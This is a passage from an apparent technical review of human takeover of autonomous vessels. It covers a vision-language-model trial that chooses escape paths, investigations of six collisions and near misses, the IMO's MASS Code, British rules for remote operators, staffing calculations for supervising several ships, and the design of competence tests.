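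The model receives the camera image with up to 15 of the short paths described earlier, each numbered, plus option 0, which is to hold position. It chooses one option by returning its number, with a few words on what the image shows, what that implies and what to do. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until a person takes over or the alert clears. If the model returns no answer or an unreadable one, the vessel holds position.

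The researchers tested 21 combinations of models and settings on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but an image generator added the fires and signs to real photographs.

The first test scored how well each model understood the scene, from 0 to 1. GPT-5 at its highest effort scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. A separate run of GPT-5 graded the responses against answers written by people. It wasn't told which model it was grading, but it may still have favoured answers that resembled its own.

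Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people looked at each scene and marked the options they found acceptable and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent agreed, and a scene could have up to three best options. The models chose by majority vote over three attempts, against simple rules that ignored the meaning of the scene:

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Response time |
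| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, low effort | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 43% | 6 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | none |

The best model made a choice that people rejected in about one scene in three. Its lead over the simple rules is uncertain because the test had only 40 scenes. Its true rate of acceptable choices could lie between 52 and 80 percent, and the starboard rule's between 35 and 65 percent. The model's measured rate is probably also too high, because it was chosen as the best of 21 candidates on those same scenes.

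In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated a minute of movement. GPT-5's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping the same course brought it 4.3 metres closer. GPT-5 gained 19.5 metres in one scene and an average of less than 2 metres in the other nine. In most of those nine, holding position, which leaves the distance unchanged, was nearly as good.

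The models did worst when the sign of danger was small. Across all models, 64 percent of answers about diver's flags fell into the lowest quarter of understanding scores, compared with 1 percent of answers about fires. Many answers misidentified the flag or a distant swimmer as a buoy. Some still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, so a supervisor could read sensible advice from a model that had not identified the danger.

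Finally, the researchers ran the whole sequence five times on the water with a diver's flag. They raised the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose, and an operator ashore took over and docked the vessel. The sequence worked, but the operators wanted shorter text, placed in the camera view, and a permanent display of who was in control.

The vessel started from rest and had one camera. The study didn't test night, rain or glare, and the model chose once and never updated its choice. The study also accessed the models over the internet, so a ship that lost its link could lose both the supervisor and the model. Christensen and colleagues therefore want to try smaller models that run on board. Newer models may be faster and better at spotting flags.

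The method could help more when the supervisor takes longer to respond. If a model takes 16 seconds, the vessel gets four seconds of useful movement before a supervisor who needs 20 seconds takes over, and 164 seconds if she needs three minutes.

### Can a person be the last barrier?

Many designs rely on the supervisor to prevent the collision when everything else has failed. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) make the best argument for this in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*. They reason that if a ship can't even bring itself to a safe state, it has met a situation its engineers didn't foresee or didn't fully understand. No fallback exists for that situation, so somebody has to improvise.

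The same reasoning also weakens the case for relying on the operator. If the engineers didn't foresee the emergency, they didn't design her screens and controls for it either. Asplund and Ulfvengren warn that the system may then hinder her.

Porter and colleagues object that people should be able to fulfil the responsibilities they hold, and that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. They also discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an accident is blamed for failures elsewhere. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone faced criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. She had been negligent, but they think others who designed and ran the system had been too.

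The simulator evidence on takeover times supports Porter and colleagues' position for cases where only seconds are left. But a ship can keep itself safe until someone is ready only if it recognises that it is in danger. If it hasn't detected a boat, an attentive supervisor may be the only chance of avoiding a collision.

A designer can keep the override for such cases without relying on it. The supervisor should count as a barrier only where the time budget exceeds her measured takeover time by a good margin. Elsewhere, the ship has to make more time, for instance by slowing down. If it can't, it shouldn't operate there without someone already at the controls. The supervisor's job description should also state the shortest takeover time the operator expects of her, so that investigators can judge whether anyone could have met it.

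## Collisions in which a person was supposed to step in

A takeover can fail because the supervisor gets no alarm, pays no attention, misunderstands the situation, has too little time, or gives an order that has no effect. The table marks which of these five problems occurred in each of six incidents. Two of the incidents come from confidential reports to CHIRP, a British programme that publishes accounts of accidents and near misses without naming the people or vessels.

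| Incident | Who was supposed to step in | Where the takeover failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VICAR 602, Baltimore, 7 August 2024 | Two observers | No attention |
| NOAA research craft, Lake Erie, 10 August 2024 | A pilot at home | No alarm, no attention, few ways to act |
| Uncrewed craft near a wind farm (confidential report) | A remote operator | Unknown |
| Uncrewed craft leaving a harbour (confidential report) | A remote operator and a support crew | No understanding, no room to manoeuvre |
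| Container ship Solong, North Sea, 10 March 2025 | The master | No effective control, by his own account |
| Supply vessel Jack Edwards, Guyana, 17 March 2024 | The chief mate | No effective control for 57 seconds |

### Baltimore: two observers, both looking elsewhere

On 7 August 2024, the uncrewed vessel VICAR 602 was running in Baltimore with its collision avoidance switched off. The plan called for three observers, but only two were watching. Both were distracted from 0757, according to the US Coast Guard's report. At 0800 the vessel struck a rowing scull, a narrow boat whose rowers sit facing backwards. An intern who was not approved to operate the vessel heard a scream and stopped the engine.

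If someone looks away from a boat moving at 5 knots for three minutes, it travels 460 metres. A scull on open water is usually easy to see at that distance. Distraction differs from the slow loss of vigilance that psychologists measure over half an hour or more, because it can happen in the first minute of a run.

A third observer might have helped, but probably less than if each observer got distracted independently of the others. In that case, if each looked away a tenth of the time, two observers would leave the water unwatched 1 percent of the time and three would leave it unwatched 0.1 percent of the time. But when people work side by side, a fault on a screen or a question from a colleague can easily distract all of them at once. It would be safer to give one observer no other task and have the others leave that person alone.

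Switching the collision avoidance back on might not have been enough either. A scull lies low in the water and reflects little radar energy, so the software could have missed it. A test team may also have good reasons to switch the function off, such as testing another part of the system. But the observers then have to do all the detecting and avoiding, so being one observer short is a greater risk. The team could have written down beforehand which combinations of missing people and disabled functions would mean cancelling the run.

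The intern had the means to stop the vessel but no authority to operate it. On a small boat in a harbour, stopping is usually the right response to a scream, so everyone present should know how to stop the boat and be allowed to do it. The same rule would be dangerous on a large ship, where an unexpected change of speed can put the ship on a collision course.

### Lake Erie: holding position with nobody looking out

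Three days later, a SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to a research laboratory of the US agency NOAA was on Lake Erie, about five miles off Monroe, Michigan, to collect water samples (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). The craft is 4.8 metres long and shaped like a surfboard.

The craft was in "adapted hold", a mode that automatically returned it to preset waypoints if it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from where its pilot wanted it. The pilot was working from home, and the craft's navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. Larger recreational boats regularly pass through the area.

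At about 19:12, a 45-foot (14-metre) motor yacht ran over the research craft at about 20 knots. Assuming it held a steady speed and course, the yacht was a mile away at 19:09 and 620 metres away at 19:11. The impact threw the yacht's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. He got up and stopped the engines. The research craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the yacht needed about $100,000 in repairs.

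Two days after the collision, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the craft's lighting and collision avoidance system (NOAA, 2024). The craft turned out to have no means of avoiding a collision. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) quotes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its findings on 27 October 2026, as stating that the craft "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action".

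The craft therefore could not raise an alarm, and only the pilot could have started a takeover. The NTSB found that he was monitoring the craft passively, which was not enough in an area that recreational boats use, and that it was operating without a proper lookout. The NTSB also found that NOAA had not adequately assessed the risk from local traffic.

But even a pilot who had been watching closely would have had few ways to prevent this collision:

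| What the pilot could have tried | What stood in the way |
| --- | --- |
| Spot the yacht on camera | The cameras were off |
| Spot it on AIS | The yacht had no AIS |
| Call it by radio | Its operator was not monitoring the radio |
| Sound a warning | The craft had no horn or other sound signal |
| Move out of its path | Nothing, if he saw it early enough |

Only the last option would have worked, and it depends on the first. If the craft could reach 3 knots and had to move 20 metres sideways, the move would take about 13 seconds. With a 20-second takeover before that, the pilot would have to recognise the danger while the yacht was still 340 metres away. At that distance, a 4-metre-wide yacht seen from ahead is about 14 pixels across in a 1,920-pixel-wide image covering 90 degrees. The craft's hull rose only about a foot above the water and the waves were three feet high, so a low-mounted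 camera would have lost sight of the yacht in every trough. Turning the cameras on would have given the pilot a chance to step in, but not a very good one.

The yacht's operator never saw the craft. He had about sixty years of boating experience and had taken several safety courses. His radar and chart plotter were off, which the rules allow for a boat of that size. The NTSB concluded that he could not act to avoid the craft because he could not easily perceive it.

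News accounts of the findings seem to disagree about whether AIS would have helped him. According to The Maritime Executive, AIS would have revealed the craft's position and movements. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the recreational boats typical of the area were unlikely to detect the craft by radar or AIS. Both accounts can be true if the craft was transmitting but few nearby boats had a receiver. In that case, fitting an AIS transmitter would meet a technical requirement without warning the people most likely to hit the craft.

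The mode's name may have been part of the problem. "Adapted hold" describes how the craft keeps its position, and a pilot can watch it do this correctly for hours without learning whether it can deal with traffic. The track-following mode in the MUNIN trials could mislead in a similar way.

### The six recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, which Swanson paraphrases and the other accounts partly quote. It asked the Coast Guard to:

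- develop a national framework of standards for uncrewed vessels, covering how easily others can perceive them, how well they can avoid collisions, and how safely they navigate;
- write those standards into federal regulations.

It asked NOAA to:

- revise its policies so that other boaters can perceive its uncrewed craft where they operate;
- test whether the operators of vessels typically found in an area can detect each craft;
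- require monitoring that matches a craft's actual level of autonomy, its operating area and its mode.

The sixth recommendation went to the manufacturer, SeaTrac Systems, which should make the SP-48 easier to perceive as far as practicable.

Only NOAA's third recommendation is directly about the supervisor. Its most important word is "actual", because the monitoring has to match what the craft can do in its current mode. An SP-48 in hold mode can't avoid anything, so by this standard its pilot should watch the surrounding water as closely as someone on board would. If the same pilot supervised a craft that reliably detected and avoided yachts, he could do other work nearby. The recommendation gives no figures, such as how often he should look or how quickly he should be able to respond.

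The three recommendations that deal only with visibility would also reduce the need for takeovers. A boater who sees a craft from half a mile away steers around it, so the pilot doesn't have to take over. Detection tests with real local boats are probably the most useful of the three, because they test the situation that arose on Lake Erie. Without them, a designer who adds a flag, a light and a radar reflector still doesn't know whether someone on a yacht at 20 knots will notice them.

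The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. According to the passage Swanson reproduces from the NTSB's report, the Coast Guard drafted a circular on best practices for autonomous ships in September 2020 and had had an internal instruction on autonomous and remotely controlled vessels in draft since July 2021. It had issued neither by the time the NTSB published its report.

Until then, much depends on operators' goodwill. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the Coast Guard found several uncrewed vessels operating in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without coordinating with the local captain of the port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for the harbour. Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* covers what appears to be the same notice, in which the Coast Guard "strongly recommends"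 that operators announce their plans as early as they can.

Swanson describes a study by a Coast Guard officer who argues that uncrewed vessels do not comply with the existing rules on keeping a proper watch. An operator whose staff watch good cameras all day can dispute that, since Rule 5 of the COLREGs allows "all available means" as well as sight and hearing. The operator of the craft on Lake Erie could not make this argument, because the cameras were off and nobody was listening.

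The Coast Guard's own trial on the Great Lakes used much closer supervision. From April to November 2026 it evaluated six Saildrone Voyagers, 33-foot uncrewed sailing craft with small electric motors. Each carried radar, an AIS transceiver and a camera, and people in control centres across three time zones piloted them around the clock, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). Using several time zones should let more pilots work during the day, but it also adds handovers between centres.

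### Two confidential reports

The first report, CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, describes a collision near a wind farm. A crew transfer vessel, a fast boat that carries technicians to the turbines, ran into an uncrewed craft that was working there. The boat was heading into the sun's bright reflection, and its crew did not see the low craft ahead. The craft sank immediately, and the boat was damaged but reached port.

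CHIRP's analysis is almost entirely about the boat's crew. CHIRP considers their loss of situation awareness the primary cause, because they relied on sight in strong glare and apparently made little use of radar and AIS. It also says they should have slowed down. It does not mention what the remote operator saw or did, so there is no way to tell whether the takeover failed for lack of an alarm, attention, time or control, or whether the operator had no chance to take over.

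The NTSB took nearly the opposite approach to a very similar collision and concentrated on the craft and its pilot. The difference is partly justified. A commercial boat normally carries radar and AIS, and its crew could see the glare and could have slowed down. The man on Lake Erie had no reason to expect an almost invisible object in his path and no duty to switch on his radar. But an investigator who asks only why the crewed boat failed to see the craft will learn nothing about takeovers. A remote operator with a good radar picture can see a fast boat coming whether or not its crew is blinded by the sun.

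The second report describes a near miss. An uncrewed craft and its support vessel were leaving a fuelling jetty when a large number of yachts sailed into the harbour and surrounded them, so neither could manoeuvre safely. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* says the traffic overwhelmed the team's ability to keep track of every vessel and its intended movements.

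The useful time for a person to step in was while the craft was still at the jetty. Once the yachts had closed in, every direction was blocked, so faster reactions would not have helped much. CHIRP's advice to seafarers is "If the picture isn't clear, don't move." A supervisor's job therefore includes deciding whether to start an autonomous or remote passage, and she needs a view of the traffic outside the harbour before she lets the craft go.

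CHIRP also writes that a remote operator can control only one vessel at a time, although a master may have several under command. Plans for one supervisor to watch several ships fit this limit as long as only one ship needs steering, but two ships surrounded by yachts at the same time would need two operators.

Both accounts rest on confidential reports, so outsiders can't check them against tracks, recordings or the other party's version. CHIRP hedges much of its analysis. For example, it suggests that routine or time pressure may have played a part but cites no evidence that either did. The reports are good evidence that such encounters happen, but they don't reliably show why.

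### The Solong: a mile from the tanker

The Solong, a crewed container ship 140 metres long, was sailing down the east coast of England on 10 March 2025 when it hit the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary with a cargo of jet fuel. Both ships caught fire, and one of the Solong's crew died.

According to an interim report published by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch in April 2025, the Solong's master took over the watch at 0700 and was alone on the bridge. Visibility in the area was patchy, between a quarter of a mile and two miles. At 0947 the Solong struck the tanker at 16.4 knots. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on its bridge.

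The master said at his trial that he had tried to switch off the autopilot about a mile from the tanker. The ship did not turn. In February 2026 a jury in London convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

At 16.4 knots, the Solong covered a mile in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If it only just met the IMO's turning limit for new ships, it needed 630 metres to change its heading by 90 degrees, so the master could have ordered that turn as late as 2 minutes and 25 seconds after the mile mark. At the mile mark it was already too late to stop, because the IMO's limit for stopping a ship of that length is 2,100 metres, more than a mile.

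By his account, the takeover began late but still in time to avoid the collision, and it failed because he did not get control of the steering. He would have had time to check the mode indicator, try again, and use another way of steering. However, the crew of HMNZS Manawanui needed ten minutes to sort out the same problem.

The verdict does not show whether the master made the attempt, because a jury gives no reasons and could have found him grossly negligent either way. He had let a large ship come within a mile of an anchored tanker at full sea speed without a second person on lookout. If he did not make the attempt, the Solong collision was a failure of attention, like Baltimore. An autonomous ship can avoid this uncertainty by recording every request to change mode, including rejected ones, with the time and the control the person touched.

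### The Jack Edwards: 57 seconds without control

On the offshore supply vessel Jack Edwards, the person who lost control had a colleague on the same bridge, and the colleague took it without meaning to. The 85-metre vessel was entering the port of Georgetown, Guyana, at night on 17 March 2024, two weeks after leaving Louisiana. The Maritime Executive gives the NTSB's reconstruction, in this order:

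| Stage | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Voyage to Guyana | The steering alarm sounds often. Someone at the shipyard has told the officers this is "something normal", and the master agrees. |
| Approach to port | The second mate has the watch. He has not put the thrusters on standby, as the operations manual requires. |
| Outside the channel | Pilots warn by radio that the vessel has left the channel. It shudders, responds sluggishly and won't hold a heading. |
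| First takeover | The master tells the chief mate to take over, because the second mate doesn't know the vessel well. |
| Second, accidental takeover | The chief mate also struggles and asks for the tunnel thrusters. The second mate goes to the aft panel to start them and takes control away from him for 57 seconds. |
| Collision | The pilot of the outbound cargo ship Julie C calls repeatedly. The Julie C then hits the starboard side of the Jack Edwards almost at a right angle. |

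Two people on the supply vessel were injured, and damage to the ships exceeded $1 million. After the collision, the crew found the starboard steering gear not working and covered in black oil. The NTSB concluded that the impact was unlikely to have caused this, because the steering gear was far from the point of contact. The agency blamed inexperience with the bridge controls, as well as the crew's habit of accepting bad steering.

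It is hard to judge how much the 57 seconds mattered. At 8 knots, for example, a vessel covers 235 metres in that time, nearly three times the length of the Jack Edwards. But the vessel was already out of its channel with faulty steering, and the chief mate had not been able to control it properly before his colleague touched the panel.

A ship may not respond to steering because its rudder is broken, it is dragging through mud, or someone else is controlling it. On the Jack Edwards, the rudder was probably broken and the ship may have been dragging through mud, so the third cause was very hard for him to spot. Weeks of false or ignored steering alarms made it even harder.

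The design let one person take control without the other agreeing or, it seems, noticing. A shore centre can easily have the same problem. It may have several desks, a senior captain who can step in, and a separate room for precise steering, as in the MUNIN trials, and each adds a way for someone to take over a ship by mistake. The workstation that loses control should sound a distinct alarm and show which workstation took over. In normal operation, the person in control should also have to release it before anyone else can take it. Emergencies need an exception, because the person in control may have collapsed. The override could be a button under a cover, which is hard to press by accident while looking for the thruster controls.

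At the first takeover, the chief mate inherited a vessel whose steering had been malfunctioning for two weeks. Its systems had not logged the steering alarms, so nobody could look up when they had started or how often they had sounded. A supervisor ashore taking over a ship with a known defect needs to see that history on screen before giving her first order, because it affects how large a turn she can count on.

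### What the six incidents cannot show

None of these vessels was an autonomous cargo ship that had detected a problem and alerted a supervisor. The uncrewed vessels were small craft. The VICAR 602 had its collision avoidance turned off, and the craft on Lake Erie had none. The Solong and the Jack Edwards had crews and ordinary steering equipment, and an ordinary autopilot holds a heading but does not detect other ships. In the four cases with enough detail to tell, no system issued a takeover request because of the approaching vessel. The incidents therefore cannot show how well alarm displays, explanations or graded warnings work, or how long a supervisor needs after an alarm.

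Taking over a small craft also differs from taking over a cargo ship. The pilot on Lake Erie needed to move his craft 20 metres, while the supervisor of a 340-metre ore carrier has to start a turn minutes earlier. But other ships can see an ore carrier from miles away in clear weather, whereas the small craft on Lake Erie and near the wind farm were hard to see, which was a central problem in both cases.

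Several things went wrong in most of the cases, and investigators worked backwards from the collision. They can more easily identify what was missing, such as a third observer or a working camera, than show that it would have changed the outcome. Operators may have run other craft with two observers or passive monitoring on hundreds of days without incident.

The largest gap is that nobody counts the takeovers that worked. Suppose supervisors failed in four dangerous encounters. If there were 40 such encounters, they succeeded 90 percent of the time, and if there were 4,000, they succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. The collision reports would look the same in both cases. The six Saildrones would have been a good place to start. If each was on the water for 200 days, their pilots supervised 1,200 vessel-days in one season, but MarineLink's account does not include how often the pilots had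 to steer away from another boat. Even a list of interventions, with the time of each and the distance to the other vessel, would let an approving authority estimate a success rate.

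## Showing that a supervisor can do the job: rules, staffing, training and tests

An authority that has to approve an autonomous ship must judge whether the supervisor will manage a takeover before years of accident figures are available. Until 2026, it also had to do this without an international code for such ships.

### The international code

The IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary, so each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) decides whether to apply it. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). Several delegations thought these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for the entry into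 force, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. In the meantime, governments are to gather evidence in an "experience-building phase". The Maritime Safety Committee ran out of time to plan this phase and postponed the planning to its December 2026 session.

The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, so it does not cover the ferry Olympia Dream Seto. It also excludes ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service, such as the NOAA craft on Lake Erie. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which could include some of the small uncrewed vessels now in use.

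These provisions matter most for a takeover:

| Subject | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | "Ample time and sufficient information" to build situation awareness and take control | How many seconds or minutes, and how to measure them |
| Override | Simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides, immediate | Whether the supervisor knows when to use it |
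| Transfer of control | Control from one place at a time, with that place shown ashore and on board | How someone takes over from a colleague who has collapsed |
| Alerts | One alert per situation if practicable, with enough information to understand the consequences | How many false alerts are acceptable |
| Records | Enough detail to reconstruct what people and software did, kept for at least 30 days | Who counts the takeovers |

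"Ample time" also appears in the COLREGs, and it is just as imprecise in the Code. In effect, the Code requires the time budget to be longer than the takeover time, but it gives no figure for either.

Under another, stricter provision, the people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. Taken literally, this rules out leaving the bridge empty while the officer rests in a cabin. A flag state could read it more generously and accept that the officer is prepared if the shipowner proves that the alarm always comes early enough for him to reach the bridge and understand the traffic.

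Under the Code, every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for it in every mode and must have the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but if anyone is on board, the master should be there too. The captains of the three Norwegian ships could therefore move ashore only once nobody else was on board. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, for instance in different time zones, but a ship can have only one at a time. The Code doesn't limit how many ships one master may be responsible for.

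The Code keeps the 2024 draft's requirement for a fallback state. Designers must define and assess each fallback state and make it testable, and the ship must raise an alert if it can't enter one. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. These requirements don't help if the sensors fail to detect a boat. The Code requires the system to maintain adequate situation awareness, but designers still have to find a way to prove that it does.

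### British rules for small uncrewed vessels

The United Kingdom already has binding rules for some operators. *The Workboat Code Edition 3* (2023), from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the UK's shipping regulator, has applied to new workboats and pilot boats since 13 December 2023. An annex extends the code's training and certification requirements to people who operate uncrewed vessels remotely. The agency's guidance notice, *MGN 703*, explains the details.

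The Workboat Code's minimum staffing and certificate requirements apply for the whole voyage. An operator who uses the radio distress system needs a certificate for the sea area where the vessel sails, even if the operator works only from an office. Only one person at a time may be the vessel's master, and that person has overriding authority.

CHIRP adds that the company must formally nominate both a master and a remote operator, and that one person may hold both roles on a small vessel. By its account, remote operators are limited to one vessel at a time but masters are not. If these permissions are combined, a master could be responsible for four vessels while steering one of them. If another ran into difficulty, she would have to choose which of the two to attend to.

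The limit also depends on what counts as control. If control means steering, one person could watch ten vessels as long as she steers only one. But in the IMO's Code, a "control action" includes acquiring and analysing information, so by that definition a supervisor who only watches a screen is performing one. The British rules don't have to follow the IMO's wording, but an owner should settle the question with the agency before deciding how many desks to build.

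### How many ships one supervisor can watch

The developer Zulu Associates eventually wants one person to monitor and operate five to ten vessels at once, according to *Autonomous Shipping*, a brochure by the law firm HFW.

The SEAMLESS project proposes that the shore crew's reduced screens switch to a full view when a ship calls for help, and that further calls go to another crew. Operators of the Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that surveys the seabed, already have the same full view.

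Krogness reports that the Oslofjord demonstration in late May 2026 showed that this is feasible in real conditions. She quotes staff of SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime, both partners in the project, and gives no figures for the number of ships per crew or the time a transfer takes. The second crew hasn't been following the ship before the transfer, so the time it needs to accept the call and learn the traffic uses up part of that ship's time budget.

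The load on the second crew depends on how often calls overlap. In the earlier illustration, a ship had ten encounters a shift and raised 1,090 alarms in 20,000 encounters, or roughly one alarm every two shifts. Suppose, then, that each ship calls once every 16 hours on average and that each call occupies a crew for 20 minutes. A ship needs someone for 1/48 of the time. When one of N ships calls, the chance that at least one of the others already has a call in progress is:

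1 − (1 − 1/48)^(N − 1)

| Ships | Calls per week | Chance that a call overlaps with an earlier one | Overlapping calls per week | Calls per week that find two crews busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 21 | 2% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 4% | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 63 | 10% | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 105 | 17% | 18 | 1.5 |

Going from two ships to six triples the number of calls but produces about 14 times as many overlaps, because many more pairs of ships can call at the same time. Most of these calls are false alarms, but with six ships, a call that really needs a person would still come during another call about once every two weeks.

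In the last column, a second crew is on standby with no ships of its own. This works well, but it halves the number of ships per crew, which removes much of the saving. If the second crew also has six ships, the two crews can still help each other, but about 2.7 calls a week across the 12 ships would come when both crews were busy. That is five times as many as if each fleet had its own reserve.

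All these figures assume that the ships call independently, an assumption that fails when they share a cause of trouble. Ships on the same route sail into the same fog. Ships with the same software have the same faults, and interference with satellite navigation can affect every ship in an area. A fault in the remote operations centre can affect the whole fleet. If two ships sail close together, a supervisor who turns one of them may also create a problem for the other.

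Suppose there is fog 2 percent of the time, and in fog each of six ships calls once an hour instead of once every 16 hours. The total number of calls rises by only 30 percent, but the number of overlaps almost quadruples, to 24 a week. During fog, 87 percent of calls overlap with an earlier one. A staffing plan based on the average week would fail on foggy days.

Owners can call in extra crews when the forecast is bad, or stagger departures so that the ships don't all reach a busy strait together. When one ship's call takes the supervisor's full attention, the others could also slow down or keep further from traffic until she is free.

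The IMO's Code sets no maximum number of ships per supervisor. A centre needs a separate staffing document for each ship. A centre with several of these documents also needs a watchkeeping plan, which every flag state that issued one must approve. Adding even a second ship may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the original approval. SEAMLESS requires alert displays to sort alerts by ship and let a supervisor pass one ship's alerts to another desk.

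An authority could use that plan to ask for the rate and length of calls, both on average and in the worst hour, and the number of crews free to help. It should also take into account that participants in the Trondheim experiment did worse with three ferries than with one. The overlap calculation covers only whether a crew is free, but supervising several ships can make a supervisor slower or less accurate even when only one ship calls for help.

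### What a supervisor has to be able to do

A supervisor needs the same knowledge of the COLREGs as an officer on watch, who usually sees an encounter develop and chooses the manoeuvre. But the supervisor often joins the encounter halfway through and has to judge the software's plan.

Airlines assess similar skills in pilots with behavioural markers, actions that an assessor can see or hear and then rate. "Good situation awareness" isn't a marker, because nobody can observe it directly. "Checks the radar before accepting the position on the chart" is. The markers below are illustrations for a supervisor:

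| Competence | How the job differs from a watch officer's | Possible marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging an encounter | She may have missed its first ten minutes | Checks the other ship's past track before deciding whether it is giving way |
| Handling the ship | She can't feel it respond, and her ships handle differently | Looks up this ship's turning data before ordering a turn |
| Knowing the software's limits | A colleague can say he is unsure, while software shows doubt only if someone programmed it to | Compares the list of detected vessels with a camera or radar, unprompted |
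| Judging a plan | She must often leave it alone | Gives a reason before overruling it |
| Keeping track of control | Software and several desks can steer the same ship | States who has control before and after each transfer |
| Choosing between ships | An officer has only one | Passes a second call on early |

Several of these are skills for working in a human-machine team, in which a person and software share a task. A good supervisor knows what the software is likely to get wrong and supplies what it lacks. For example, if an approaching vessel's officer announces his intentions by radio, she should enter them into the system if she can, because the software may not be able to pick up radio calls. She also has to know when to hand control back.

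A candidate can learn to show a marker, such as saying "I have control", without checking that they do. Two assessors may also rate the same behaviour differently, so it makes sense to have several assessors rate the same recordings independently before anyone's certificate depends on the result. Markers can't replace assessing the outcome, because a candidate who shows every marker but passes 50 metres from a tanker has failed.

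### Training standards in force and in draft

The basic standard for ships' officers is the STCW Convention of 1978, which sets international requirements for training, certificates and watchkeeping. Its authors had people on board in mind. The new rules mostly add to it:

| Standard | Status | What it asks of a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STCW Convention | In force for seafarers | A certificate for the relevant duties on board |
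| IMO's Code, chapter on manning and training | Voluntary since July 2026 | Qualifications at least at STCW level, plus training in remote operation, the centre and each ship |
| British Workboat Code and guidance notice | In force, with the notice as an interim measure | The certificates for a crewed workboat |
| British training framework for remote operators | Pilot, under review | Courses and supervised service ashore |
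| IMO guidance on training | To follow during the experience-building phase | Not yet settled |
| Mandatory IMO training standards | To follow later | Not yet settled |

The Code is not quite consistent on operators' qualifications. In one place, flag states "may" consider the STCW standards for jobs in a remote operations centre, but in another, remote operators should hold qualifications at least at that level. Flag states may also treat the centre as if it were connected to the ship's bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of such centres to decide that.

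The committee also postponed a proposal from Saudi Arabia to cover human-automation interaction in the Code, and will consider the subject during the experience-building phase. The IMO has therefore settled less about this interaction than about any other part of the supervisor's job, although it is where the job differs most from a watch officer's.

Britain is piloting a more detailed training framework. Previously, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Training and Certification Review*, the agency assessed operators' training when it approved a vessel's safety case, or when a training provider volunteered a course for recognition. The agency's *RO Training Descriptor* divides the new framework into three phases. In the first, the candidate takes a course and receives a certificate of proficiency, a training record book and a logbook. In the second, after training on the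 company's procedures, the centre and the vessel, she stands watches at the centre and completes the tasks in the record book. The third is a course that prepares her for the management level.

At that level she also needs a seagoing qualification. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Certification Framework* accepts workboat certificates, STCW management-level certificates, and some certificates for fishing vessel officers with a conversion. This requirement will exclude some capable people. The gamers in Trondheim did as well as the navigators, but the task needed little seamanship, so the result is a weak argument for dropping the requirement.

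The record book from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency includes a statement by a master that the candidate is suitable. A master who has worked beside someone for months can judge her reliability and teamwork well, but will rarely have seen her take over. In the earlier illustration, a supervisor had a real reason to step in about once every 20 shifts, so in 60 shifts of supervised service the master would have only about three chances to see her do it. The rest of the evidence that she can take over has to come from a test.

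### A test that could justify approval

The Code requires a test plan that the flag state has approved. The plan must cover faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states. Simulation cannot replace full-scale trials. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before certification. The Code does not set a pass mark for takeovers, so the owner and the flag state have to agree on one.

A defensible test has to include situations in which the right response is to do nothing. Otherwise a candidate can pass by taking over every time. It also needs problems that the ship reports and problems that it doesn't:

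| Situation | Right response | Mistake it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ship calls and its plan is bad | Overrule it | Accepting whatever the ship proposes |
| The ship calls and its plan is sound | Leave it alone | Taking over because an alarm sounded |
| No call, but the sensors have missed a boat | Step in | Relying on alarms |
| No call and nothing wrong | Keep watching | Intervening out of boredom or nerves |
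| Two ships call together | Deal with the more urgent and pass the other on | Trying to handle both |
| The alarm names the wrong vessel | Find the real threat | Believing the diagnosis |

Experts should agree on the right response to each situation before any candidate sees it, as in the Norwegian researchers' method. In training, the centre can still use situations that the experts disagree on.

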